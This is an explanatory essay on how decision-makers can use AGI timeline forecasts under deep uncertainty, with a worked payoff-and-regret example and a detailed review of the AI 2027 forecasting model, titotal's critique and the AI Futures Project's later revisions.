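# How to Use AGI Timeline Forecasts in Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty

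## What AGI timeline forecasts are and the ways to use them

An AGI timeline forecast gives the probability that artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability by each future date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most cognitive work at or above human level, though forecasters' exact definitions vary. Forecasters may survey AI researchers, pool the guesses of many volunteers, extend past trends in what AI systems can do, or build mathematical models of AI research. People consult these forecasts because many worthwhile projects take years to produce results. The value of a doctorate, a new law or a research programme begun today may depend heavily on whether those results come before AGI or well after it.

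On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field from the research organisation RAND. Forecasters still disagree by decades, and a decision-maker who waits for them to agree may have to wait until AGI arrives.

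### What the date refers to

A forecast date is of little use unless the forecaster names the event it refers to, which forecasters call the milestone. The word AGI covers several milestones. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions, which range from matching a well-educated adult across the core areas of cognition to changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also separate three stages that people often treat as one. First, a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Later, businesses and the public use it widely. Later still, its effects appear in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

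These stages can be far apart. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electric power into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release), so the lag for AI may be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

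Which milestone matters depends on the decision. People who guard against dangerous uses of AI need to know when the first capable system will exist, whereas an education ministry can plan around the later date when employers start to change whom they hire. In 2024 wargames, players' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Someone who hears only "AGI in 2028" can't tell which level of capability the speaker means. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, deals with this problem by dating several milestones separately. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says the Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached roughly when a company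 would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### The spread behind the median

Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over the years in which the milestone might arrive, not just a single year. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. The mode is the most likely date. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which the chance reaches 90%.

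For AGI these figures differ a good deal because the distributions are right-skewed, meaning they rise steeply to a peak in the near future and then fall away in a long tail of later dates. They have this shape because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take fifty years or a century if current methods stall. The long tail makes the median later than the peak.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is well known for expecting AGI soon, as an example. At the time of Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Summarizing this forecast as "four years" would leave listeners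 thinking of three to five years, although Kokotajlo's 80% interval spanned about 25 years and left a one-in-five chance of dates outside it. Ord's own distribution is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. It is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

The gap between mode and median has already caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, and many media outlets reported the year in its title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

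For planning, the most useful figure is often the probability that AGI arrives within a given period, rather than the mode or the median. Someone whose project will finish in 2033 needs the chance that AGI arrives before 2033, and can read it off the distribution. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term (which ends in January 2029), 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. An official who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

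### Two forecasts from 2026

Informed people still disagree widely. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the AI Futures Project's dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of a report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

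The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute polled its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have strong records on other forecasting questions. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

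Panelists gave these dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so without the assumption, the experts' 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but comparing the panel's 2050 date directly with an unconditional forecast makes the panel look more confident than it was.

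The milestones differ too. The panel's AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It counts only once more than half the panelists agree that it exists. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match a higher standard of skill, that of the best people in each field, but it doesn't have to be affordable, on sale or recognised by a panel. The higher standard would make it arrive later than the panel's AGI, and the missing conditions would make it arrive earlier. These differences could explain a few years of the gap, but they could explain twenty only if a company had AI better than the best human experts for two decades and nobody managed to sell it at a tolerable price.

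Some of the remaining difference may arise because the panel answered half a year before the AI Futures Project's revision. Most of it looks like disagreement, which is common in this field even when people use the same definitions and evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates.

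### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer can price fire policies with some confidence because it has long records of fires, even though it cannot know which houses will burn next year. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called measurable chances like these "risk" and chances that nobody can measure "uncertainty." AGI forecasters have no record of past arrivals from which to measure such chances.

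*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the future will unfold, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and AGI timelines involve all three. Forecasters disagree about the model, including how much AI will speed up its own development. Those who share a model put different probabilities into it. And a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh the security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

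Ord and Lempert's group draw different advice from this. Ord thinks that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should widen everyone's distribution, since a person who disagrees with an equal is wrong about half the time. He also warns that a wide distribution doesn't justify picking whichever date is convenient. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot act as if it won't erupt just because experts find that credible too.

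Lempert and colleagues argue that subjective probabilities represent what people know rather badly when many uncertainties depend on one another, and that they become more useful late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties remain. They would rather test plans against a very large number of possible futures and look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well across all of them. They illustrate the difficulty of forecasting with essays from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another thought rising productivity would make three hours a long day's work, and nobody in 1893 could have known which guesses were good.

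In practice the two positions are closer than they look, because Lempert and colleagues allow people to use probabilities but ask them to work out how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In simple cases, this takes only a little algebra.

### An example with three plans

Suppose a small research group has to choose among three plans, and the value of each depends only on whether AGI arrives early, before the group's longer projects can produce results, or late. The fast plan is to publish practical guidance within the year, and it scores 10 if AGI arrives early and 3 if it arrives late. The slow plan is to train new researchers, and it scores 0 if AGI arrives early and 12 if it arrives late. The mixed plan splits the staff between the two and scores 6 if AGI arrives early and 8 if it arrives late. The scores are invented and their units are arbitrary.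 Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives early.

| Plan | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Expected value | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 3 + 7*p* | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Slow | 0 | 12 | 12 − 12*p* | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 6 | 8 | 8 − 2*p* | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The expected value of a plan is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. This is 12 − 12*p* for the slow plan, 6*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 2*p* for the mixed plan, and 3 + 7*p* for the fast plan. A break-even probability is a value of *p* at which two plans have equal expected values. It is 0.40 for the slow and mixed plans, and 5/9, or about 0.56, for the mixed and fast plans. Below 0.40 the slow plan has the highest expected value, from 0.40 to about 0.56 the mixed plan does, and above that the fast plan does.

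So a forecast matters to this group only if it could move *p* across one of those two points. If news raised *p* from 0.05 to 0.35, early AGI would be seven times as likely, but the group should still follow the slow plan. If *p* then rose to 0.60, the group should switch directly to the fast plan. Crossing a break-even point by a small margin hardly matters, because the plans on either side are almost equally good there. At *p* = 0.42, the mixed plan is worth 7.16 and the slow plan 6.96, so wrongly choosing the slow plan would lose only 0.2.

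The range in a real forecast can include both points. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. If that is the milestone that matters and "early" means before 2028, the best plan is slow at 35%, mixed at 50% and fast at 65%. The choice of cut-off date can matter as much as the choice of forecaster. On the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord describes, the chance of arrival is 28% by January 2029 and 63% by January 2033. If two groups use this forecast and have the same payoffs, a group whose slow projects mature by the earlier date should choose the slow plan, and a group whose projects need until the later date should choose the fast plan.

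The break-even points also depend on the payoffs, which people dispute too. Suppose a second group thinks early AGI would be a disaster for anyone unprepared, so it scores the slow plan at −10 in that case, where the first group scored it at 0. The slow plan is now worth 12 − 22*p*, and its break-even point with the mixed plan drops from 0.40 to 0.20. At *p* = 0.30, the second group should take the mixed plan while the first stays with the slow one. Better forecasting would not settle their disagreement about the payoffs.

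If the group can't agree on *p* at all, it can compare plans by regret, which is the gap between a plan's payoff and the payoff of the best plan for the same circumstances. If AGI comes early, the best payoff is 10, so the mixed plan has a regret of 4 and the slow plan has a regret of 10. If AGI comes late, the best payoff is 12, so the mixed plan again has a regret of 4 and the fast plan has a regret of 9. The mixed plan therefore has the smallest maximum regret, at 4, compared with 9 for the fast plan and 10 for the slow plan.

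The statistician L. J. Savage described the rule of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret, and Lempert and colleagues drew on it for their idea of robustness. They also note that participants in a group decision can manipulate the result by misreporting how much weight they give to each future, and that the rule can be far too sensitive to an unlikely disaster. The example has this second fault. At *p* = 0.02 nearly everyone would take the slow plan, with an expected value of 11.76, but the rule still selects the mixed plan, at 7.96. People who have some idea of *p* can therefore lose a lot of expected value by following the rule, though it is sensible for those who have none.

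The same table shows the most a better forecast could be worth. At *p* = 0.5, the group's best choice is the mixed plan, with an expected value of 7. If it could learn the date in advance, it would take the fast plan in the early case and the slow plan in the late one, for an average of 11, so perfect foresight is worth 4. At *p* = 0.1 it would be worth only 1, because the group would already be choosing the right plan nine times in ten. Real forecasting falls well short of perfect foresight and may be worth nothing. For example, a study that would leave *p* between 0.42 and 0.54 whatever it found could not change the group's choice of the mixed plan.

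### Ways to use a forecast

Decision-makers handle *p* in roughly five ways. Some act on an explicit model, which computes a forecast from stated equations and parameter values. Outsiders can then trace how each assumption affects the date and point out any that are wrong.

Others use judgement to adjust a model's output for what its equations leave out. Forecasters call the result an "all-things-considered" forecast, and the AI Futures Project publishes such forecasts alongside its models' output.

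A third group takes its probabilities from expert judgement, gathered through a survey, a panel or a prediction market. The decision-maker doesn't have to build a model, but survey answers can shift by years depending on how the question is worded.

Decision-makers can also reason qualitatively, from arguments about what is speeding AI up or holding it back, without settling on a number. The research group in the example needs good reasons to think that *p* is below 0.40, but it does not need to know whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.3.

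Finally, a planner can make decisions that don't depend on a forecast date. One way is to choose a plan whose results are acceptable whenever AGI arrives. Another is to introduce a safeguard when a specific event is observed, such as an AI system passing a test for a dangerous ability. This works only if the event is observed early enough to put the safeguard in place before it is needed.

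## Acting on an explicit model: the AI 2027 forecast and its critics

Critics have checked the explicit model behind *AI 2027* in unusual detail. Lifland and Jurkovic published the model in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which came out with the scenario in April 2025 and included the code and their reasons for each number. They used it to forecast when a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could take over the programming at an AI company, would arrive. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents would write the code for experiments but not have to choose which experiments to run.

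Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date in two ways. One extends a trend in the length of tasks AI systems can do. The other starts from a test of research engineering and accounts for the abilities an AI would still lack after mastering it.

### The time-horizon method

The trend comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then tests AI systems on the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

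In METR's data, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. From 2024 onwards it doubled about every 3.5 months, but that estimate is based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real work, but he required ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. A working year is 2,000 hours, so ten working years is 80,000 times a 15-minute horizon, or a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months and end in April 2031.

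That calculation assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. Lifland gave this a 45% probability. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer. With superexponential growth, the same 16 doublings take 37 months and end in April 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better systems in-house than they have released.

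### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

The second method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR also built. Lifland and Jurkovic treated a score of 1.5 as mastery of the benchmark, roughly what they thought the best human would get with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

RE-Bench tasks are small and self-contained, and a scoring program gives the AI feedback. Real research code is messier, so Lifland and Jurkovic listed what a system would still have to learn and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's median was 18 months for handling projects that take a person about a month. He allowed another 3 months for large codebases, 6 for working without outside feedback, 1.4 for running several projects at once, 1.7 for the specialised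 work of an AI company, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. Including the first 18 months, the total is 42.5.

Forecasters at FutureSearch filled in the same list, and their medians add up to 74.6 months. They allowed 18 months for working without feedback, three times Lifland's figure. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* they endorsed the method and gave a median of January 2032, compared with Lifland's December 2028. The method makes it easy to see where two forecasters differ, but it cannot show which of them is right about a system that nobody has built.

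It may also lead everyone to dates that are too early. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are poor at guessing what a task requires, so they discover new gaps after AI systems cross the old ones. People once thought, for example, that chess required general intelligence. A reply in the same discussion concedes the danger but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work than RE-Bench is. To account for this problem, Lifland allowed 5.5 months for unknown gaps, and FutureSearch allowed 14.7.

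### The research speed-up and the simulation

Both methods first estimate how many months of progress remain at the 2024 rate. The simulation then shortens that time, because AI systems that help with research should speed up work on their successors. Lifland started with a speed-up to algorithmic research of around 1.1 times and raised it gradually to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters assumed that algorithms and growth in computing power each supplied half of AI progress, and applied the speed-up only to the algorithmic half. At a multiplier of 8.5, overall progress is therefore (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

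The forecast is the probability distribution of dates produced by thousands of runs of this calculation. In each run, the program draws values for most of the parameters from the forecaster's ranges, picks one of the three growth patterns, and moves forward day by day until the superhuman coder arrives. With Lifland's parameters, the time-horizon method gave a median of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. The interval for the benchmarks-and-gaps method ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

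### Why the superexponential curve reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model and its code. titotal (2025) objected most strongly to the superexponential curve.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. After *n* doublings the time elapsed is

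4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months without exceeding it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the 45 months after March 2025, and the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

| Doublings | Time horizon, in working time | Months elapsed, each doubling 10% shorter | Months elapsed, every doubling 4.5 months |
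|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 8.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 29.3 | 45 |
| 16 | 8 years | 36.7 | 72 |
| 20 | 131 years | 39.5 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 43.1 | 135 |

Exponential and superexponential growth are hard to tell apart for the first year, but they reach the tenth doubling more than a year apart. The required horizon also matters much less under superexponential growth. Lifland requires a horizon of ten years, which is 80 times the 1.5 months Jurkovic requires. That difference adds 28 months to the wait under exponential growth, but less than eight under superexponential growth.

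The date depends instead on how quickly the doublings shorten. If each takes 5% less time than the last, the curve reaches Lifland's ten years after 51 months, in mid-2029. At 10% it takes 37 months, and at 15% it takes 28, which brings the date forward to July 2027. The April model fixed this number at 10% in every superexponential run. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled choosing it crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable.

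The starting horizon also hardly affects the forecast. As titotal pointed out, the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shortening, here 4.5/0.1, which doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. This is implausible, because a system that can barely do anything ought to be further from replacing programmers than one that can work for 15 minutes.

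The AI Futures Project answered this in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland argued that each doubling gets easier because of what AI systems can already do, so the doubling time depends on the current horizon, not the date. A lower starting horizon therefore requires a longer first doubling. This is a good answer to the nanosecond case. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so under Lifland's rule the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the curve would take more than 160 years to reach infinity. But this doesn't help anyone choose between 5%, 10% and 15%.

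### Weak evidence and many possible curves

Lifland and Jurkovic expected each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last, mainly for two reasons. The horizon had grown faster since 2024, and they thought a person needs fewer new skills to go from one-month projects to two-month ones than from one-day projects to two-day ones. The critic titotal thought the recent speed-up could just as easily be a one-off gain from new training methods, or a switch to a faster but steady rate. titotal also doubted the argument about skills, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

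By December the project had replaced its argument from the recent speed-up with a different one. METR defines a task's length by how long people take over it, so an AI that can do everything people can do, at a high enough success rate, has an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. That seems right, and it makes a curve that reaches infinity much less strange. But the argument doesn't establish whether the acceleration starts at horizons of hours, months or decades, and the date depends on that. Lifland estimated the difficulty of various doublings from his own experience of coding. By his estimates, each doubling is about 7% shorter than the one before at horizons of hours to weeks, and about 30% shorter at weeks to years.

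Past data can't determine the shape of the growth curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. The critique then compared six curves, each supported by an argument.

| Assumed growth of the time horizon | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
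|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The April model's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's parameters and the research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the faster rate of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at a horizon of about 10 hours | Never | Never |

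These are illustrations, and titotal endorsed none of them, but they show that the choice of curve largely determines the forecast. Lifland, who said he liked this part of the critique, told AXRP that timelines forecasts will have to rest on intuition until people agree on which trend to extend and what level on that trend counts as AGI.

The second method had the same problem. The simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered himself, not the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. When titotal used a computer to fit the curve's maximum as well, the result implied that AI systems were already close to the maximum score. Lifland reasonably replied that this fit was absurd, because METR's own reference solutions score well above that maximum. Still, someone had to choose the maximum by judgement, and readers could easily have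 thought the resulting dates came from the data.

### What Lifland conceded and what he defended

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo the day titotal published the critique. He announced a $500 reward for the errors titotal had found, under the project's existing scheme for rewarding error reports. He agreed that a graph the team had promoted as its prediction did not represent a typical run of the model, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the second method.

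Lifland stood by his conclusion. He called the model the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it let others see and correct his reasoning. He had already revised it in May, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. Its two methods now gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. He said that even someone who ruled out any built-in superexponential growth but accepted everything else would get more than 10%.

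At first Lifland also doubted that the critique would move his median much. He later changed his mind because titotal had run the model backwards in time and found that it gave a research speed multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI assistance had slowed researchers down. The cause was a programming error. Lifland had meant the gain over unaided research to grow steadily from 0.1 to 7.5, which would make the multiplier 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 and gave 3.06. Correcting the error delayed the median by nine months.

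After all the corrections that titotal and Johnson had prompted, along with a few of the team's own, the time-horizon median had moved from August 2027 to November 2029, according to the December response. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%. (The project replaced the whole model soon afterwards.)

The response describes such shifts as normal in a young field, but they are large enough to change a decision. Suppose the research group from the earlier example, choosing among a fast, a slow and a mixed plan, counts AGI as early if a superhuman coder arrives before 2028. If the probability of early AGI is 55%, the group's best choice is the mixed plan. If it is 30%, the best choice is the slow plan. A group that trusted the April model would have moved half its staff because of mistakes in the model's equations.

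### Whether robust plans exist

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. The critic titotal calls the forecast's model a shoddy toy model and has seen some readers base life decisions on it. In closing, titotal advises readers to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong.

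*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the technical criticism but disputes this advice. Its author found that short timelines had led people to move into AI safety, save more, save less in order to donate more, and delay doctorates, house purchases and children. The author considers all of these reasonable hedges, because none does irreversible damage if AGI comes late. But some people who put off having children for several years will be unable to have them later. Short timelines also led some people to save more and others to save less, so readers of a forecast still have to work out the hard part of the decision themselves.

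The essay is more persuasive when it argues that inaction is also a bet. Someone who ignores the forecast and stays in the same job is relying on another untested model, in which the next decade resembles the last. Lifland gives the example of a student considering law school, who may sensibly enrol despite expecting a 10% chance of AGI before graduation. If the student refuses to estimate that chance, they must still either enrol, as if AGI were far off, or stay away, as if it were close.

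The essay expresses doubt that any good robust plans exist for AI policy. A person who expects AGI within a few years might immediately join a state government or work with the current administration, while one who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Someone who does a little of each may be of little use in either case. The essay compares this to what economists call a corner solution, where the best choice lies at one extreme.

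For example, suppose half the research group's staff is too few to do either job properly, so the mixed plan now scores only 3 if AGI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late. The fast plan still scores 10 and 3, and the slow plan 0 and 12. The mixed plan's regret is then 7 if AGI arrives early and 8 if it arrives late. Its largest regret, 8, is lower than the fast plan's 9 and the slow plan's 10, so a group that minimises its maximum regret would still choose the mixed plan.

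The mixed plan would be a poor choice. If *p* is the probability of early AGI, the mixed plan has an expected value of 4 − *p*, which is never more than 4. The fast plan is still worth 3 + 7*p* and the slow plan 12 − 12*p*. These are equal at *p* = 9/19, or about 0.47, where each plan is worth about 6.3, and at any other probability the better one is worth more. So the better of the two always beats the mixed plan by at least about 2.8. The group would do better even by tossing a coin between them, which gives an average of 5 if AGI arrives early and 7.5 if it arrives late.

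In the original example the mixed plan scored 6 and 8, beating the coin toss in both cases. Whether a good middle plan exists therefore depends on how dividing the work affects what gets done. A group gains by running two projects if the first few people on each produce most of its results. But if a project achieves little until it reaches a certain size, splitting the staff wastes their effort. Neither side of the argument can settle this in general, because the answer differs between kinds of work, such as writing policy briefs and building a laboratory.

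Lifland agrees with much of titotal's advice, and thinks people should mostly avoid actions that would be disastrous if AGI came late. But he objects that nobody can follow the advice without at least rough probabilities. A plan that is robust if AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years may be reckless for someone who gives even a little weight to the dates that AI company executives expect. The critique gives no probability for AGI by 2030, so it's hard to know which plans titotal would call robust. The modified example partly supports Lifland. A group that refuses to estimate *p* can reject the mixed plan, but to choose between the other two it has to judge whether *p* is above or below 0.47.

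That still doesn't make a bad model better than none. Commenters under titotal's essay argued this with two precedents from economics. Paul Samuelson forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and politicians used the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* to justify austerity before other economists found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases the numbers gave a weak conclusion more authority than it deserved. One commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested that anyone who wants to use models should collect many, including some in which progress stalls, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight. This would protect a decision-maker from one team's mistakes, though the weights would again be a matter of judgement.

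### What acting on a model requires

Before acting on a model, a decision-maker should know which assumptions affect its forecast most. In Lifland's tests in May 2025, the most important assumption was built into the model's equations and had no range around it. The April model treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of progress, although discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Correcting this moved the time-horizon median by 13 months, while adding a range to the 10% shortening moved it by only one month. The April forecast's wide 80% interval accounted for errors in the numbers but not for this error in the equations. A useful sensitivity test therefore replaces parts of the model's structure as well as its numbers, as titotal did with the six curves.

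Such errors are hard to find in one's own model. The team had not run its model backwards before publishing, which would have exposed the programming mistake. Two outsiders, paid $500 each, prompted most of a 27-month correction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, remarked that the way to get criticism this good is to post the wrong answer at length on the internet. A funder or ministry that plans to spend heavily based on a private model could pay for the same scrutiny before it commits the money.

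The last step is to check whether the decision changes without the weakest assumption, which here is superexponential growth. Lifland's revised models give a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 with this assumption, but the chance may be little more than 10% without it. The first research group, with its original payoffs, prefers the slow plan at any probability below 40%, so it can act without deciding whether growth will be superexponential. The second group, which scores the slow plan at −10 if AGI arrives early, switches to the mixed plan at 20%, so its choice depends on the assumption. It can still compare the two possible mistakes. If the true chance is 10%, it loses 2 points by choosing the mixed plan over the slow one, but if the true chance is 40%, it loses 4 points by choosing the slow plan over the mixed one. This group should therefore take the mixed plan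 unless it has good reason to reject superexponential growth.

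## Adjusting and revising a model: the AI Futures Project from December 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025 and revised its forecasts three times in the next eleven months. Its forecasters published their own dates alongside the model's output and explained why they differed. Their dates moved years later with the new model, then earlier again with the revisions. The last revision followed an estimate to which the model had assigned almost no probability.

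### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation in three stages, the first of which ends when an Automated Coder arrives. This stage still relies on METR's time-horizon trend, but ties it to "effective compute" rather than directly to the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It grows faster if AI helps the researchers, and more slowly if chips, money or staff run short. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the simulation calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it.

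The second stage, which ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research taste improves, and the acceleration fades.

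The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 model had. With median parameters, the old model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave 2032. The authors say this change came mostly from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence about AI. In particular, they now expected a smaller speed-up in the years before AI can do all the coding.

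A decision-maker who followed AI news throughout 2025 would have had little warning of this change, because the problem was in the model's equations. People who read the model's critics had more warning, because corrections to the old model had already moved its time-horizon median about halfway to 2032.

### Two ways to adjust the output

With Lifland's parameters, the new model gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid 2032, mainly because the model probably had undiscovered limitations and mistakes, and because it did not represent the possibility that AI companies would run short of training data. He also moved the late end of his 80% interval from 2062 to 2085. The early end was mid 2027.

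These dates are for the Automated Coder. The 2032 date in the comparison of the two models is for the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger system, and doesn't include Lifland's adjustment. Someone who saw "2032" in both places could easily think the model and Lifland agreed.

Lifland defended the allowance for unknown mistakes by pointing to his record. The April 2025 model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, he had said 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no superhuman coder had arrived yet and he was judging his old adjustment by a newer forecast.

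He adjusted the forecast for the period after the Automated Coder in the opposite direction, raising the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years from the model's 43% to 60%. He did so mainly because the model leaves out the help AI could give in designing and making chips, and in automating the wider economy. Adding his year and a half to every date in the model would therefore misstate his view of the later milestones.

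Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, which conflicted with the model. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, but he still gave his intuition some weight because it had served him well over the past decade. His median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

An intuition like this is hard to add to a model because nobody can tell how much of it the model already includes. Kokotajlo based his intuition partly on how much AI coding had improved in the past year, which the time-horizon trend already measures. Lifland's worry about training data is easier to account for because the model clearly leaves it out.

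### April 2026: faster doublings

By April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. (Lifland's starting point is slightly earlier than his December figure because it comes from a January version.) This time, most of the change came from data. METR had revised its set of tasks, and newly tested systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now chose 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

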